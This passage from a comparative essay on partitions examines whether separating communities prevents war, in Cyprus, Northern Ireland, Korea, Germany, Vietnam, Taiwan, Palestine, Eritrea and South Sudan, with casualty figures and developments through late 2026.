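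Cyprus became independent in 1960 under a constitution that ruled out both goals. The president had to be a Greek Cypriot and the vice-president a Turkish Cypriot, and each could veto decisions on foreign affairs and defence. Turkish Cypriots got three of the ten ministries, 30% of civil service posts and 40% of the army, much more than their share of the population. Tax laws needed a majority of each community's members of parliament. Britain, Greece and Turkey became guarantors, with the right to act, alone if necessary, to restore the arrangement. A separate treaty allowed 950 Greek soldiers and 650 Turkish ones on the island.

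The government was soon deadlocked over taxes, the army and local government. Many Greek Cypriots felt the constitution had been imposed on them, since nobody had voted on it and it gave the minority so much power. In November 1963 President Makarios proposed thirteen amendments that would have removed most of the Turkish Cypriots' vetoes and quotas. Turkey rejected them, and fighting began in Nicosia, the capital, on 21 December.

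More than 500 people died over the following months. About 25,000 Turkish Cypriots, roughly a quarter of the community, fled into enclaves that their own fighters guarded. Some Greek Cypriot writers argue that Turkish Cypriot leaders moved them to prepare for partition. Lindley thinks this is mostly wrong, citing a detailed study by Richard Patrick that found most refugees moved only after Greek Cypriots had killed, abducted or harassed Turkish Cypriots nearby. They often left clothes and furniture behind because they expected to be home within months.

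The number of mixed villages had been falling for a long time, and the violence made it fall faster:

| Year | Mixed villages | Share of all villages |
|---|---|---|
| 1891 | 346 | 43% |
| 1931 | 252 | 36% |
| 1960 | 114 | 18% |
| 1970 | 48 | 10% |

United Nations peacekeepers arrived in March 1964, at first numbering almost 6,400. The largest crisis after that came in November 1967, when Greek Cypriot forces attacked two villages and killed more than 20 Turkish Cypriots. Turkey threatened to invade, and Greece withdrew thousands of troops it had sent to the island in breach of the treaty. The two communities began talks in 1968, and Makarios lifted most restrictions on movement out of the enclaves.

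### The coup and the invasion

On 15 July 1974 Greece's military government overthrew Makarios and installed Nikos Sampson, a former EOKA gunman whom Turkish Cypriots knew as a militia leader in the fighting of 1963. Union with Greece seemed imminent. Turkey invaded on 20 July, and within three days both Sampson and the government in Athens had fallen.

At the first ceasefire, Turkey held only a small area between the north coast and Nicosia. It took most of its territory in a second offensive in mid-August, after peace talks in Geneva collapsed, and ended up with 37% of the island. About a third of Greek Cypriots fled south. Roughly a third of Turkish Cypriots later moved north, many under a 1975 agreement. Only a few hundred Greek Cypriots live in the north today.

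The timing of the invasion affects whether the partition was justified. The invasion began while Sampson was in power and Turkish Cypriots had good reason to be afraid. The second offensive, which produced most of the separation, began three weeks after he left office. It also exposed Turkish Cypriots to attack if they were still in the south or in villages the Turkish army had not reached. On 14 August, as the offensive started, Greek Cypriot gunmen murdered more than 100 people in three villages near Famagusta and more than 80 men from Tochni, in the south. These massacres show how dangerous it was to be a stranded minority, as Kaufmann's theory says, but the army meant to rescue Turkish Cypriots had increased the danger.

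### Separation or the Turkish army

Fewer than 20 people died in or along the buffer zone between 1974 and 2007, by Lindley's count. Scholars have disagreed about why.

Johnson attributes the absence of renewed war in Cyprus after 1974 to separation. He classes the 1974 division as a complete partition and the 1964 division, after which war returned within five years, as an incomplete one. Of the possible explanations he checked, only the completeness of the separation differed between the two cases. Both wars were short, ended in a truce, were followed by the presence of peacekeepers, and killed relatively few people compared with other civil wars.

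This comparison within one island avoids many of the problems of comparing different countries. But Johnson did not include the Turkish army in his list of rival explanations. Turkey had 650 soldiers in Cyprus under the treaty before 1974 and kept 30,000 or more there afterwards. Because the separation and the larger garrison began together, the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl credit Turkish deterrence, and their best evidence comes from before the complete separation. They point out that violence between the communities nearly stopped after 1964, although the partition was still a patchwork of enclaves. The political violence from 1968 to 1974 was among Greek Cypriots, with extremists attacking moderates who wanted a settlement. The war of 1974 began with a coup organised from Athens and an invasion from Turkey, whereas the security dilemma would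 predict neighbours attacking one another out of fear.

Their account has some weaknesses. A quarter of Turkish Cypriots had already moved before the calm of the late 1960s, so that calm may not show that deterrence works without separation. They also describe 1967 as a return to violence, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that violence had almost ended, though the way the crisis ended is consistent with their argument. Most importantly, Turkish deterrence failed in July 1974, when the Greek officers went ahead despite Turkey's obvious military advantage, perhaps because the United States had talked Turkey out of invading in 1964.

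That failure suggests that a threat from across the sea was less reliable than troops on the ground. Lindley combines the two explanations, arguing that partition made Turkey's superiority clearer by giving its army a permanent, well-marked position on the island. He also thinks the buffer zone keeps small incidents from escalating. As evidence, he notes that there are more incidents where the zone is narrow, as in Nicosia, than where it is wide. This is suggestive, but Nicosia also has far more people and soldiers close to the line.

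The Republic of Cyprus, governed by Greek Cypriots, tested Turkey's deterrent twice in the 1990s. In 1996 it encouraged a motorcycle protest that broke into the buffer zone, and two Greek Cypriots were killed within a few days. In 1997 it announced plans to buy Russian anti-aircraft missiles. Turkey threatened to destroy them, and the Republic never deployed them on the island.

Lindley estimated that the Turkish army could conquer the rest of Cyprus in about three days. The peace therefore doesn't meet Kaufmann's condition that each side be able to defend its territory. It depends on the Turkish side being satisfied with what it holds and on the Greek Cypriots, who would like to change the border, being too weak to try.

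Since the Turkish Cypriot authorities opened the crossings in 2003, large numbers of people from each side have visited the other side, with remarkably little violence. This suggests that contact is not dangerous in itself. It is weaker evidence that the two communities could live together peacefully, because visitors can go home to villages that the other side does not control.

### Counting the lives

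Johnson (2022) concludes in *Partition and Peace in Civil Wars* that partition is unlikely to end an ongoing war but can help prevent its return. Cyprus fits the second conclusion, but that does not show that the division did more good than harm.

In *An Assessment of the Partition of Cyprus* (2007), Kaufmann proposed that a partition succeeds only if fewer people die than would have under any alternative. He found the overall effect of the 1974 partition uncertain by this test, because the partition came so soon after the coup that nobody can know what Sampson's government would have done. He was confident that communal killing would have recurred without partition, and guessed that more people would have died in the end.

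By O'Leary's figures, the invasion killed about 7,500 people. Violence between the communities had killed fewer than 600 in the eleven years before the coup. At that rate, it would have taken well over a century to kill as many people as the invasion did. Kaufmann's guess therefore requires much worse violence than that of the 1960s, such as a campaign of mass expulsion. Sampson's record made such a campaign a serious possibility in July. It was much less likely by mid-August, when he had fallen and moderates were in charge in Nicosia and Athens, though the war had made reprisals more likely.

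The partition of Cyprus also compares unfavourably with Northern Ireland. The Troubles killed about 2.3 per 1,000 people in Northern Ireland over three decades. The invasion of Cyprus killed nearly 12 per 1,000 in a month and drove about a third of the population from their homes. Far fewer people might have died in a negotiated division with an organised population exchange, so these figures count more against partition by invasion than against separation itself.

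### Talks without a settlement

In April 2004 both communities voted on a UN plan to reunite Cyprus as a federation of two regions. About 65% of Turkish Cypriot voters approved it, but 76% of Greek Cypriot voters rejected it. Many Greek Cypriots objected that some Turkish troops would stay for years, that Turkey would remain a guarantor and that many refugees would not get their homes back. Cyprus joined the European Union a week later, still divided. Lindley thought the plan repeated the vetoes and group quotas that had caused deadlock in 1960, and saw little reason to replace a stable partition with a constitution that might fail.

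The next major attempt collapsed at the Swiss resort of Crans-Montana in July 2017. The parties had come close on several questions, but not on Turkish troops and the guarantors' right to intervene. The partition has preserved this commitment problem, and no treaty has yet offered one side security without frightening the other. Turkish Cypriots remember 1963 and want the troops as insurance against a Greek Cypriot majority, while Greek Cypriots see them as the main danger because of what happened in 1974.

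In October 2025 Turkish Cypriots elected Tufan Erhürman as their leader with nearly 63% of the vote. He favours a federation, unlike his predecessor, Ersin Tatar, who wanted two separate states. A year later Nikos Christodoulides, the president of the Republic, said he and Erhürman agreed that a solution must follow UN resolutions, according to UA.News' *Christodoulides cites agreement on UN resolutions for Cyprus*.

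Progress since then has been slow. On 9 November 2026 the two leaders agreed to open two more crossing points. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish Cyprus pitches new proposal to ‘change dynamics’ of talks* reports that the UN envoy had said beforehand that they were further apart than she had hoped on how to restart formal negotiations. They met again later that month but made no progress on further crossings, and the Cypriot newspaper Politis, in *They leave it all to António Guterres* (2026), judged a wider conference with the guarantors before the end of the year increasingly unlikely. Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called both leaders to New York for 10 December, three weeks before he leaves office, according to HuffPost Greece (2026).

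The lack of violence may make a settlement harder to reach. Neither community faces an urgent threat, and each would have to accept risks for benefits it might never see. People have also built on land that its former owners still claim, and most Cypriots are now too young to remember a shared island.

### What the two islands have in common, and what they do not

The main differences between the two cases go well beyond how completely each partition separated people:

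| | Northern Ireland | Cyprus |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller community before partition | Protestants, 26% of Ireland | Turkish Cypriots, 18% of the island |
| Stay-behind minority | Catholics, 34% | A few hundred Greek Cypriots in the north today |
| Outside military power | Britain, which the IRA was fighting | Turkey in the north, and UN troops between the sides |
| Deaths during the division | About 500 in Belfast, 1920–22 | About 7,500 in 1974 |
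| Deaths afterwards | About 3,500 from 1969 to 1998 | Fewer than 20 along the buffer zone by 2007 |
| Agreed way to change the border | Referendums, north and south | None |

The two cases differ most in their guarantors. In Cyprus a foreign army protects one community and stands between it and the other, whereas in Northern Ireland the British army patrolled among both communities and many Catholics came to see it as an enemy. Guarding a ceasefire line is much simpler than searching houses in a hostile district, so separation probably makes deterrence easier, in addition to any direct effect it has. The Republic of Ireland never came close to invading, which is one reason the Troubles remained a local conflict while Cyprus had a war between armies.

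Wealth doesn't explain the difference. Britain in 1969 was much richer than Cyprus in 1974, and statistical studies generally associate higher income with peace, so income alone would have predicted the opposite result. Britain's wealth may help explain why the Troubles never became worse, since Britain could afford to keep public services running and maintain a large army and police force for thirty years.

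Population size affected whether separation was possible. Turkish Cypriots numbered little more than 100,000, and those who moved north could take over houses that a larger number of Greek Cypriots had left. Northern Ireland had around half a million Catholics in the early 1970s, and there were no empty homes for them in the south. A government that wanted to separate the two communities as in Cyprus would have had to expel far more people, and might have started the war it was trying to prevent.

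The two cases suggest that a minority left behind by partition can become a source of later conflict, particularly if the new government treats it badly and a neighbouring state claims the territory. Cyprus, with almost no minority left on either side, has not had that kind of conflict since 1974. But Northern Ireland's minority was about as large in the quiet 1950s as at the start of the Troubles, and larger still when the Troubles ended, so how the state governed the minority must have mattered as well as its size.

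A dispute can remain unsettled through a long peace. By 1968 Northern Ireland had gone more than forty years without large-scale violence, not much less than the 52 years Cyprus has now had. But it had no agreed way to change the border, and nationalists had no hope of joining its government. The 1998 Agreement left open which state Northern Ireland should belong to, but almost all the parties there now accept that voters will decide. Greek and Turkish Cypriots have no such agreement, so they would have no accepted way to resolve a crisis if Turkey withdrew its troops or tried to annex the north.

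## Korea, and other nations divided between rival political systems

Koreans on both sides of the border speak the same language, and until 1945 they had lived under one government for more than a thousand years. American and Soviet officials divided the country that year for military convenience, and by 1948 it had a communist government in the north and an anti-communist one in the south. Korea is therefore a test of whether a border can contain a conflict between political systems. The original border lasted less than five years before a war that killed about three million people. The current one runs close to it and has held since 1953.

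Germany, Vietnam and China also split between communist and anti-communist governments after the Second World War. Germany reunited peacefully, Vietnam reunited through a long war, and China and Taiwan remain divided.

### A line for accepting a surrender

Japan had ruled Korea since 1910. When it was about to surrender in August 1945, Soviet troops were already entering the north and no American troops were nearby. On the night of 10 August, officials at the Pentagon asked two colonels, Dean Rusk and Charles Bonesteel, to work out where each army should accept the Japanese surrender. They chose the 38th parallel. In a note printed with the U.S. State Department's *Draft Memorandum to the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, Rusk recalled that American forces could not have got that far north if the Soviets had objected, but the line kept Seoul, the capital, on the American side. He was surprised when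 the Soviet government accepted it. About 16 million Koreans lived south of the line and 9 million north of it.

The line was supposed to be temporary. The same memorandum recommended putting all of Korea under a single civil administration as soon as practical, and the Allies planned a joint trusteeship until the country could govern itself. But talks on a joint government had failed by 1947, and each occupying power was backing Korean politicians who shared its outlook. The United Nations supervised an election in the South alone in May 1948. The Republic of Korea took over there in August and the Democratic People's Republic of Korea in the North in September, and each claimed the whole peninsula.

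Some Koreans moved to the side that matched their politics. After the northern authorities gave landlords' property to poor farmers in 1946, many landowners, Christians and former collaborators with Japan fled south. But the South still had a large left-wing movement, and many others there opposed holding a separate election in the South because it would make the division permanent. On the island of Jeju, rebels rose against the election in April 1948. Estimates collected by Tufts University put civilian deaths in that conflict at between 15,000 and 30,000. In October, soldiers in the port of Yeosu mutinied when they were ordered to Jeju, and about a thousand more civilians died as the army regained control.

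Left-wingers in the South were in much the same position as a minority that stays behind after a partition. The government enrolled suspected communists in the Bodo League, an organisation meant to re-educate them. After the North invaded in 1950, southern police and soldiers killed tens of thousands of its members, many of whom had never been communists. This is a problem for Kaufmann's view that people in an ideological war can save themselves by changing sides or keeping quiet. League members had formally changed sides, but the authorities did not believe them.

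### The war of 1950–53

Soviet troops left Korea in December 1948 and American troops in June 1949. Over the following year the two Korean armies fought repeatedly along the parallel. On 25 June 1950, North Korea invaded with Soviet tanks and Stalin's approval. Its leader, Kim Il Sung, expected southern communists to rise up and help him win quickly.

Both sides tried to unify the country by force. North Korea had taken about 90% of the South when an American-led UN force drove its army back. The UN force crossed the 38th parallel in October 1950 and nearly reached the Chinese border before China intervened and pushed it south again. By mid-1951 the front had settled near the original line, but the fighting went on for two more years.

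Tufts University reports a consensus that at least one million civilians died in the Korean War. The Anzac Portal's *Aftermath of the war*, an Australian government history, estimates about 700,000 civilian deaths in the South and 900,000 in the North. The Peace Research Institute Oslo puts all deaths, including soldiers, at around three million, with a range of 1.5 to 4.5 million. Three million is about a tenth of Korea's population, though some of the dead were Chinese and American. As a share of the population, the war was far deadlier than the partition of India or the invasion of Cyprus, so there is no reason to assume that ideological divisions are milder than ethnic ones.

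Korea was, in effect, partitioned twice. The division of 1945–48 was meant to avoid a conflict between the occupying powers, but it left two rival armies facing each other with no outside force in place to keep the peace. The armistice of 1953 divided the country again, after a war that neither side could win.

### What has kept the armistice in force

Negotiators held 158 meetings before the commanders signed the armistice on 27 July 1953. DocsTeach's *Korean Armistice Agreement* notes that no nation is a signatory. Syngman Rhee, the South's president, refused to accept the armistice because he wanted to keep fighting until Korea was united. U.S. Forces Korea's *The Korean War Armistice Agreement* (1953) describes its terms as "purely military in character" and binding until a final peaceful settlement. A conference in Geneva in 1954 failed to produce one.

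The communist negotiators wanted to return to the 38th parallel. The UN side insisted on the front line, which was easier to defend, and eventually got its way. Each army withdrew two kilometres, creating a demilitarised zone four kilometres wide. The armistice barred both sides from bringing in more troops or new kinds of weapons. A commission of ten officers, five from each side and with no chairman, was to settle any violations by negotiation, so it could do nothing if the two sides disagreed.

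The limits on weapons soon collapsed. In 1957 the United States accused North Korea of breaking them and announced that it would no longer observe them either. It kept nuclear weapons in the South from 1958 to 1991. The peace survived, so the limits probably weren't essential to it.

The American garrison probably mattered more. The United States signed a defence treaty with South Korea in October 1953 and still has about 28,500 troops there. They are too few to stop an invasion alone, but an attack that killed many of them would very likely bring the United States into the war. Feffer calls this a "tripwire confrontation" and sees it as proof that partition shifted the superpower conflict to another level instead of ending it. The garrison also restrained the South, whose army an American general commanded, even in peacetime, until 1994.

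North Korea also deters attacks by the South and the United States. Seoul is about 50 km from the border, within range of North Korean artillery. In 1994 the American government considered bombing the North's nuclear reactor at Yongbyon but negotiated instead, partly because of the destruction a war was likely to cause.

### Raids, bombings and a nuclear programme

North Korea sent more infiltrators into the South in the late 1960s, and more than 700 soldiers and infiltrators died between 1966 and 1969. In January 1968, 31 North Korean commandos got within a few hundred metres of the South Korean president's residence. In 1983, North Korean agents set off a bomb in Burma that killed 21 people, including four South Korean ministers. In 1987, North Korean agents blew up an airliner with 115 people on board.

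Since the 1990s, the deadliest clashes have been at sea. The armistice listed the islands off the west coast that the UN side would keep, but it did not draw a maritime border. The UN commander later drew one himself, and North Korea has never accepted it. The two navies fought there in 1999 and 2002. In 2010 a torpedo sank a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors. An international investigation blamed North Korea, which denies responsibility. The same year, North Korean artillery killed four people on one of the islands. The contrast with the land border supports Carter and Goemans's argument that an obvious line reduces disputes, though the land border also has a four-kilometre buffer that the maritime border lacks.

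The land border isn't entirely quiet either. Cole (2026) reports in *North Korea drops new constitution* that a landmine wounded three South Korean soldiers in the demilitarised zone on 21 September 2026. Investigators concluded that the mine was made in North Korea, which denied responsibility.

North Korea tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017, and it continues to test missiles. These weapons make an American or South Korean invasion less likely, but they could also weaken the American guarantee to defend South Korea. North Korea says its newest long-range missile can reach the American mainland, so a president who defended Seoul might be putting American cities at risk. The long truce gave North Korea time to build these weapons, which shows that a partition can keep the peace for decades while the damage a new war would do keeps growing.

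### From one nation to "two hostile states"

For decades both governments said Korea was one nation, and each called for reunifying it under its own system. Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul cited by Kunitsyna, argues that each had long since stopped acting as the peninsula's only lawful government. At the end of 2023, Kim Jong Un, Kim Il Sung's grandson, declared that North and South were two hostile states and ordered officials to remove unification from the North's constitution.

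North Korea published the full text of its revised constitution on 11 November 2026. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy*, Article 2 names South Korea, along with China and Russia, as a bordering country, but does not say exactly where the border is on land or at sea. The text also gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate the power to use them. It doesn't call the South an enemy, although Kim had called it the "most hostile state" in a speech that March.

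Scholars disagree about whether North Korea's removal of unification from its constitution makes war less likely. Lee Jung-chul of Seoul National University told reporters that the change laid the groundwork for peaceful coexistence, according to The Korea Herald's *N. Korea removes 'unification' reference from constitution*. Edward Howell, an Oxford specialist on North Korea, told Cole that it makes the South a permanent enemy and lets Kim portray the South as the aggressor, because only the South's constitution now calls for unification. Chapman and Roeder's theory supports Lee's view, since a state that gives up its claim to territory has less reason to invade. But Kim may find it easier to threaten a foreign country with nuclear weapons than people he describes as fellow Koreans.

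Kim Jong Un may have dropped unification mainly to protect his government from the example of a much richer South. East Germany similarly removed the German nation and the goal of unification from its constitution in 1974. Its people had not given up on unification, however, and in 1990 they voted for parties that promised to join West Germany.

The two Koreas are not negotiating. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has said he will not try to absorb the North and wants a permanent peace to replace the armistice. He acknowledged in September that dialogue had ceased, according to The Korea Times' *Lee reaffirms commitment to establishing peace regime on Korean Peninsula* (2026). US President Donald Trump ordered a cut in joint military exercises with the South in August and said he expected to meet North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, before the end of the year, but he left Asia on 19 November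 without seeing him. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump sought Kim summit before Asia trip* cites a Wall Street Journal report that American officials had discussed declaring the Korean War over, and that North Korea had set conditions they could not accept. An administration official denied any push for a summit. The Standard's *Why Kim didn't meet Trump, despite the hype* (2026) points out that Kim needs a deal less now that Russia gives him economic and military support.

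### Germany, Vietnam and Taiwan

The other three divisions also began with two governments that each claimed to represent the whole nation:

| Division | Outside protection | Movement across the line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1949–50 | No garrison after June 1949 | Guerrillas and border raids | Full-scale war within a year |
| Korea since 1953 | American garrison in the South; Chinese alliance with the North | Infiltration, mostly stopped | No full-scale war |
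| Germany, 1949–90 | Large American and Soviet garrisons | Civilians leaving the East | No war; peaceful unification in 1990 |
| Vietnam, 1954–75 | American advisers in the South, then combat troops until 1973 | Fighters and supplies through Laos and Cambodia | War; unification by force in 1975 |
| China and Taiwan since 1949 | American navy from 1950; a defence treaty from 1955 to 1979 | A strait about 130 km wide | Shelling and crises, but no full-scale war |

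In all four divisions, each side began by claiming the whole nation, so those claims can't explain why only two led to full-scale war. How each side acted on its claim mattered more. The two German governments renounced force and established formal relations in 1972, though West Germany kept unification as a goal. North Vietnam decided in 1959 to support an armed struggle in the South.

Vietnam also had a demilitarised zone. The Geneva agreements of 1954 divided the country at the 17th parallel until an election in 1956, which the southern government refused to hold. Several thousand communists had stayed in the South, where they helped start an insurgency. North Vietnam supplied it along trails through Laos and Cambodia, bypassing the zone. North Korea had no such route, since its only land border with the South is the demilitarised zone. It also had few allies there, because the southern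 left had been largely destroyed by 1953. A defensible border therefore protects a state only if its opponent cannot go round it or find enough allies already inside.

Vietnam also shows the limits of a guarantor. The United States had more than 500,000 troops there in 1968 and still could not end the insurgency. American forces did prevent an outright northern victory while they stayed. The last American combat troops left in March 1973, under an agreement that let northern troops already in the South remain, and Saigon fell two years later.

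South Korea was also invaded soon after the American garrison left, and East Germany collapsed within a year of Soviet leaders making clear that they would not use their troops to save it. Taiwan is the exception. The United States withdrew its last troops in 1979 and ended the defence treaty, but China has not invaded in the 47 years since. The strait makes an invasion difficult, and the United States still sells Taiwan weapons without saying whether it would fight.

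Taiwan also counts against the idea that formal recognition makes partition safer. China has threatened war if Taiwan declares independence, and a 2005 Chinese law authorises force in that case. Leaving Taiwan's status unsettled may therefore be safer for now than trying to settle it.

Germany was peaceful partly because its garrisons were so large that any war there could have become a nuclear war between the superpowers. But more than 2.5 million people had left East Germany by 1961, when its government built the Berlin Wall to stop others from leaving. At least 140 people died at the Wall. North Korea has closed its borders much more completely. Dividing people by political system is particularly difficult because many of them would prefer to live under the other system, and a government that lets them leave may lose too many people to survive. If it locks them in, the border keeps the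 peace between governments by denying people a choice about how to live.

### Whether the armistice ended the war or froze it

In a frozen conflict, the fighting has stopped but the parties have not settled what they were fighting about. Korea fits this definition well because it has no peace treaty and the South still claims the whole peninsula in its constitution.

By any of the time limits that researchers use to judge whether a war has ended, the 1953 armistice ended the Korean War. Incidents since then have killed a tiny fraction of the number who died in the three years before it, and South Korea has become a rich democracy. A peace treaty might reduce the danger of another war, but governments have broken many treaties.

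The case for calling the conflict frozen depends on how likely another war is, and 73 years of peace are limited evidence of that. If the risk of war had been 1% a year throughout, there would still have been a 48% chance of avoiding one for that long. The record is strong evidence only against an average risk above about 4% a year, at which the chance of such a long peace would have been around 5%. A risk of 1% a year would mean a 40% chance of war in the next fifty years, this time with nuclear weapons on both sides.

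Korea is the most informative of the four cases because it includes both a failed partition and a lasting one between the same two governments, on nearly the same line. It shows that separating rival systems is not enough to prevent a war between them. It doesn't show which later change made the second partition last, because the American garrison, the fortified border and the experience of a ruinous war all came at once.

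The four cases are not independent either. The same two superpowers armed the rival governments, and the United States sent its navy to protect Taiwan because of the war in Korea. Both superpowers wanted to avoid a nuclear war, so they had reason to restrain their allies as well as support them. None of the four cases shows how rival governments would behave without such patrons. Korea came closest in the year between the American withdrawal and the North's invasion, but the North depended on Soviet tanks to invade.

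## Palestine, Eritrea, South Sudan, Nagorno-Karabakh and Czechoslovakia

The five partitions in this section have much less in common than those of Korea, Germany and Vietnam, which all grew out of one superpower rivalry. Palestine has had repeated wars since the United Nations voted to divide it in 1947. Eritrea left Ethiopia by agreement, but the two countries were at war five years later. South Sudan has mostly avoided war with Sudan but had a civil war of its own. Azerbaijan reconquered Nagorno-Karabakh after almost thirty years. The Czechs and Slovaks separated without violence.

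### Palestine

Britain had ruled Palestine for thirty years when it referred the problem to the United Nations in February 1947. About 650,000 Jews and 1.2 million Arabs lived in Palestine. The United Nations' *The Origins and Evolution of the Palestine Problem*, an official history whose wording leans towards the Palestinian case, describes how a committee of eleven countries split over what to do. Seven wanted two states with a shared economy and an international Jerusalem. India, Iran and Yugoslavia wanted a federation, and Australia backed neither proposal. The majority thought partition would bring "finality", because under any other arrangement both sides would keep pressing for changes. Chapman and Roeder made a similar argument sixty years later. The General Assembly approved partition on 29 November by 33 votes to 13, with 10 abstentions. Jewish leaders accepted the plan and Arab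 leaders rejected it.

The plan separated Jews and Arabs very badly. The Jewish state would have had 498,000 Jews and 497,000 Arabs, including about 90,000 Bedouin, while the Arab state would have had 725,000 Arabs and only 10,000 Jews. Jerusalem would have been about half Jewish and half Arab. An undivided Palestine would have had a Jewish minority of about 608,000, while the minorities in the plan's three territories would have totalled about 607,000. Partition would therefore have changed who was in a minority but left the number of people in one almost the same, at least until Jewish immigration altered the balance.

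Nobody was ready to enforce the plan. A UN commission was supposed to take over from the British with the help of an armed militia, but the militia never formed and the commission never reached Jerusalem. In the first three months after the vote, 869 people died. Israel declared independence in May 1948 as the British left, and the neighbouring Arab states invaded. By the armistices of 1949, Israel held about 78% of Palestine, while the plan had given it roughly 55%. Around 700,000 Palestinians had lost their homes, and historians still argue over how many fled the fighting and how many were driven out by Israeli forces. *Self Determination, Dissent and the Problem of Population Transfer* counts their displacement as an expulsion, one of many forced or semi-forced transfers that came with the century's independence movements. About 150,000 Palestinians stayed in Israel. Jordan took the West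 Bank and Egypt took Gaza, so the planned Arab state never came into being.

Israel fought its neighbours again in 1956, 1967 and 1973. In 1967 it captured the West Bank and Gaza, which put most Israelis and Palestinians back under one government's control.

In "The Holy Land Divided" (2001), Alexander Downes drew on Palestine, Bosnia and Kosovo to argue that partition is better than power sharing or autonomy, according to Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl's summary. The history gives his argument some support. Israel's Arab citizens never started a war, while the Palestinian uprisings of 1987 and 2000 broke out in territory that Israel had occupied and settled. But the Arab citizens' restraint also counts against the view that a partition fails when it leaves a minority behind. Chapman and Roeder cite Byman's explanation that Israeli Arabs had no institutions of their own and no control over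 their schools, so they struggled to build a separate national identity.

Gaza is a bigger problem for the theory. Some defenders of partition say that Israel kept too many Arabs after 1948. O'Leary thinks this kind of argument is probably untestable, because its supporters can blame any disaster on an imperfect partition. Gaza after 2005 comes close to a test. Israel withdrew its roughly 8,000 settlers that year and guarded the boundary with a fence, so the separation was complete. In October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, led an attack through the fence that killed about 1,200 people. Gaza's health ministry says the war that followed killed more than 70,000 Palestinians. Downes could reply that Gaza was never a state, since Israel controlled its airspace, its coast and most of its trade. That is true, but it means that separation alone isn't enough, contrary to what Kaufmann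 first claimed.

A ceasefire took effect in October 2025, though Israel has continued to attack Hamas members in Gaza. On 29 November 2026 Israel's security cabinet approved a first, limited deployment of the international force that the UN Security Council had authorised a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Board Of Peace Officials Brief Trump And UN On Gaza Developments* (2026) quotes the Israeli foreign minister as saying the troops would come from Morocco and Uganda. The Times of Israel's *Board of Peace hails Gaza ‘turning point’* mentions soldiers from Burundi and Kosovo instead.

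Hamas says it will hand over its weapons in stages while Israeli troops withdraw, but Israel has not accepted those terms, according to Arab News' *Who will really govern Gaza as Israel clears limited multinational force?*. Each side has reason to fear going first, because a disarmed Hamas couldn't make Israel finish withdrawing, and Israel would have to invade again to recover its position after it left. Staged exchange is a sensible answer to this commitment problem, since neither side has to give up everything at once. Someone must still punish cheating, however, and The Times of Israel expects the peacekeepers to accept only the rifles Hamas chooses to give them.

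More than 150 countries now recognise a Palestinian state, but roughly 700,000 Israelis live in the West Bank and East Jerusalem, which makes a new border difficult to draw. A border that left the larger settlements in Israel would put fewer Israelis inside the Palestinian state but would make that state harder to govern and defend.

### Eritrea

Eritrea's border with Ethiopia comes from treaties that Ethiopia signed between 1900 and 1908 with Italy, which then ruled Eritrea. In 1991 Eritrean rebels and their allies from Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, overthrew the Ethiopian government after a long war. The new Ethiopian government let Eritreans vote on independence, and in April 1993 more than 99% of voters chose it. Few partitions have started under better conditions, since the border was old, voters had approved independence, and Ethiopia had agreed to it.

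But nobody had marked the border on the ground, and officials from both countries claimed to govern some of the villages along it. Ethiopia had lost its whole coastline and still needed Eritrea's ports, while most of Eritrea's exports still went to Ethiopia. When Eritrea introduced its own currency in 1997, the two governments quarrelled over how traders should pay. In May 1998, after a skirmish near the small town of Badme, Eritrea sent in tanks. The war lasted two years and, by common estimates, killed at least 70,000 people.

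Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl write that Ethiopia and Eritrea went to war "even after a complete separation of their populations". The separation wasn't complete. During the war Ethiopia deported about 75,000 people of Eritrean origin, arguing that many had become foreigners by voting in the 1993 referendum. A similar number of Ethiopians left Eritrea, many of them under pressure. Both minorities suffered once the war began, but they didn't cause it.

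In 2002 an international commission awarded Badme to Eritrea, but Ethiopia would not hand it over. The two armies faced each other for the next sixteen years and came close to war again in 2005. Abiy Ahmed, who became Ethiopia's prime minister in 2018, accepted the ruling and signed a peace declaration with Eritrea's president, Isaias Afwerki. Abiy won the Nobel Peace Prize for it. But the border crossings soon closed again, and the peace came to look more like an alliance against the Tigrayans, who had dominated the previous Ethiopian government. Eritrean troops fought alongside Ethiopia's army in Tigray from 2020 to 2022.

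The alliance did not last. Eritrea had no part in the agreement that ended the Tigray war, and in 2023 Abiy began saying publicly that access to the Red Sea was vital to Ethiopia's survival. Eritrea took this as a threat to its port of Assab. Both countries moved troops towards the border in 2025, and that October Ethiopia accused Eritrea of preparing for war together with a faction of the Tigrayans' party. In February 2026 Ethiopia demanded that Eritrea withdraw soldiers from Ethiopian territory. Eritrea called the accusation false.

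Eritrea is the most damaging case for Chapman and Roeder, even though their data count it as a success because the peace lasted two years. They expect a recognised border to leave the two sides with few joint decisions, but Eritrea and Ethiopia still had to make them about trade, currency and ports. They expect leaders to hesitate before a war between states, but a local skirmish grew into one within days. They expect a rump state to lose interest in its lost territory, but Ethiopia's interest in the coast revived after thirty years. The case does less damage to Carter and Goemans's finding about old boundaries, because an old line can prevent disputes only if both governments know where it runs.

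The security dilemma between mixed communities explains very little about the war that began between Eritrea and Ethiopia in 1998. The leaders of both countries came from movements that had fought side by side, and many of them shared a language, Tigrinya. Cederman and colleagues list disputes between new successor states as a side effect of changing borders, and that description fits this war better than any theory of ethnic hatred does.

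### South Sudan

Southern Sudanese rebels fought the government in Khartoum for most of the period from 1955 to 2005. Autonomy brought peace in 1972, but the government abolished it in 1983. The 2005 peace agreement offered autonomy again, but this time the southerners kept their own army and could vote on independence after six years. Those terms addressed the commitment problem by giving them some protection if Khartoum broke its word again. In January 2011 almost 99% of southern voters chose to leave, and South Sudan became independent that July.

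The border followed provincial boundaries as they stood when Sudan left British rule in 1956. This left South Kordofan and Blue Nile in the north, although many people there had fought on the southern side. The agreement promised the two areas only a consultation. War broke out in South Kordofan a month before South Sudan's independence and soon spread to Blue Nile. Sudan also took citizenship away from southerners living in the north.

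Abyei, a district claimed by both countries, was supposed to hold its own referendum. It never did, because the two sides could not agree whether Arab herders who spend part of the year there should vote. Sudan's army seized Abyei in May 2011, and about 100,000 people fled. UN peacekeepers arrived soon afterwards, but the district's status remains unsettled.

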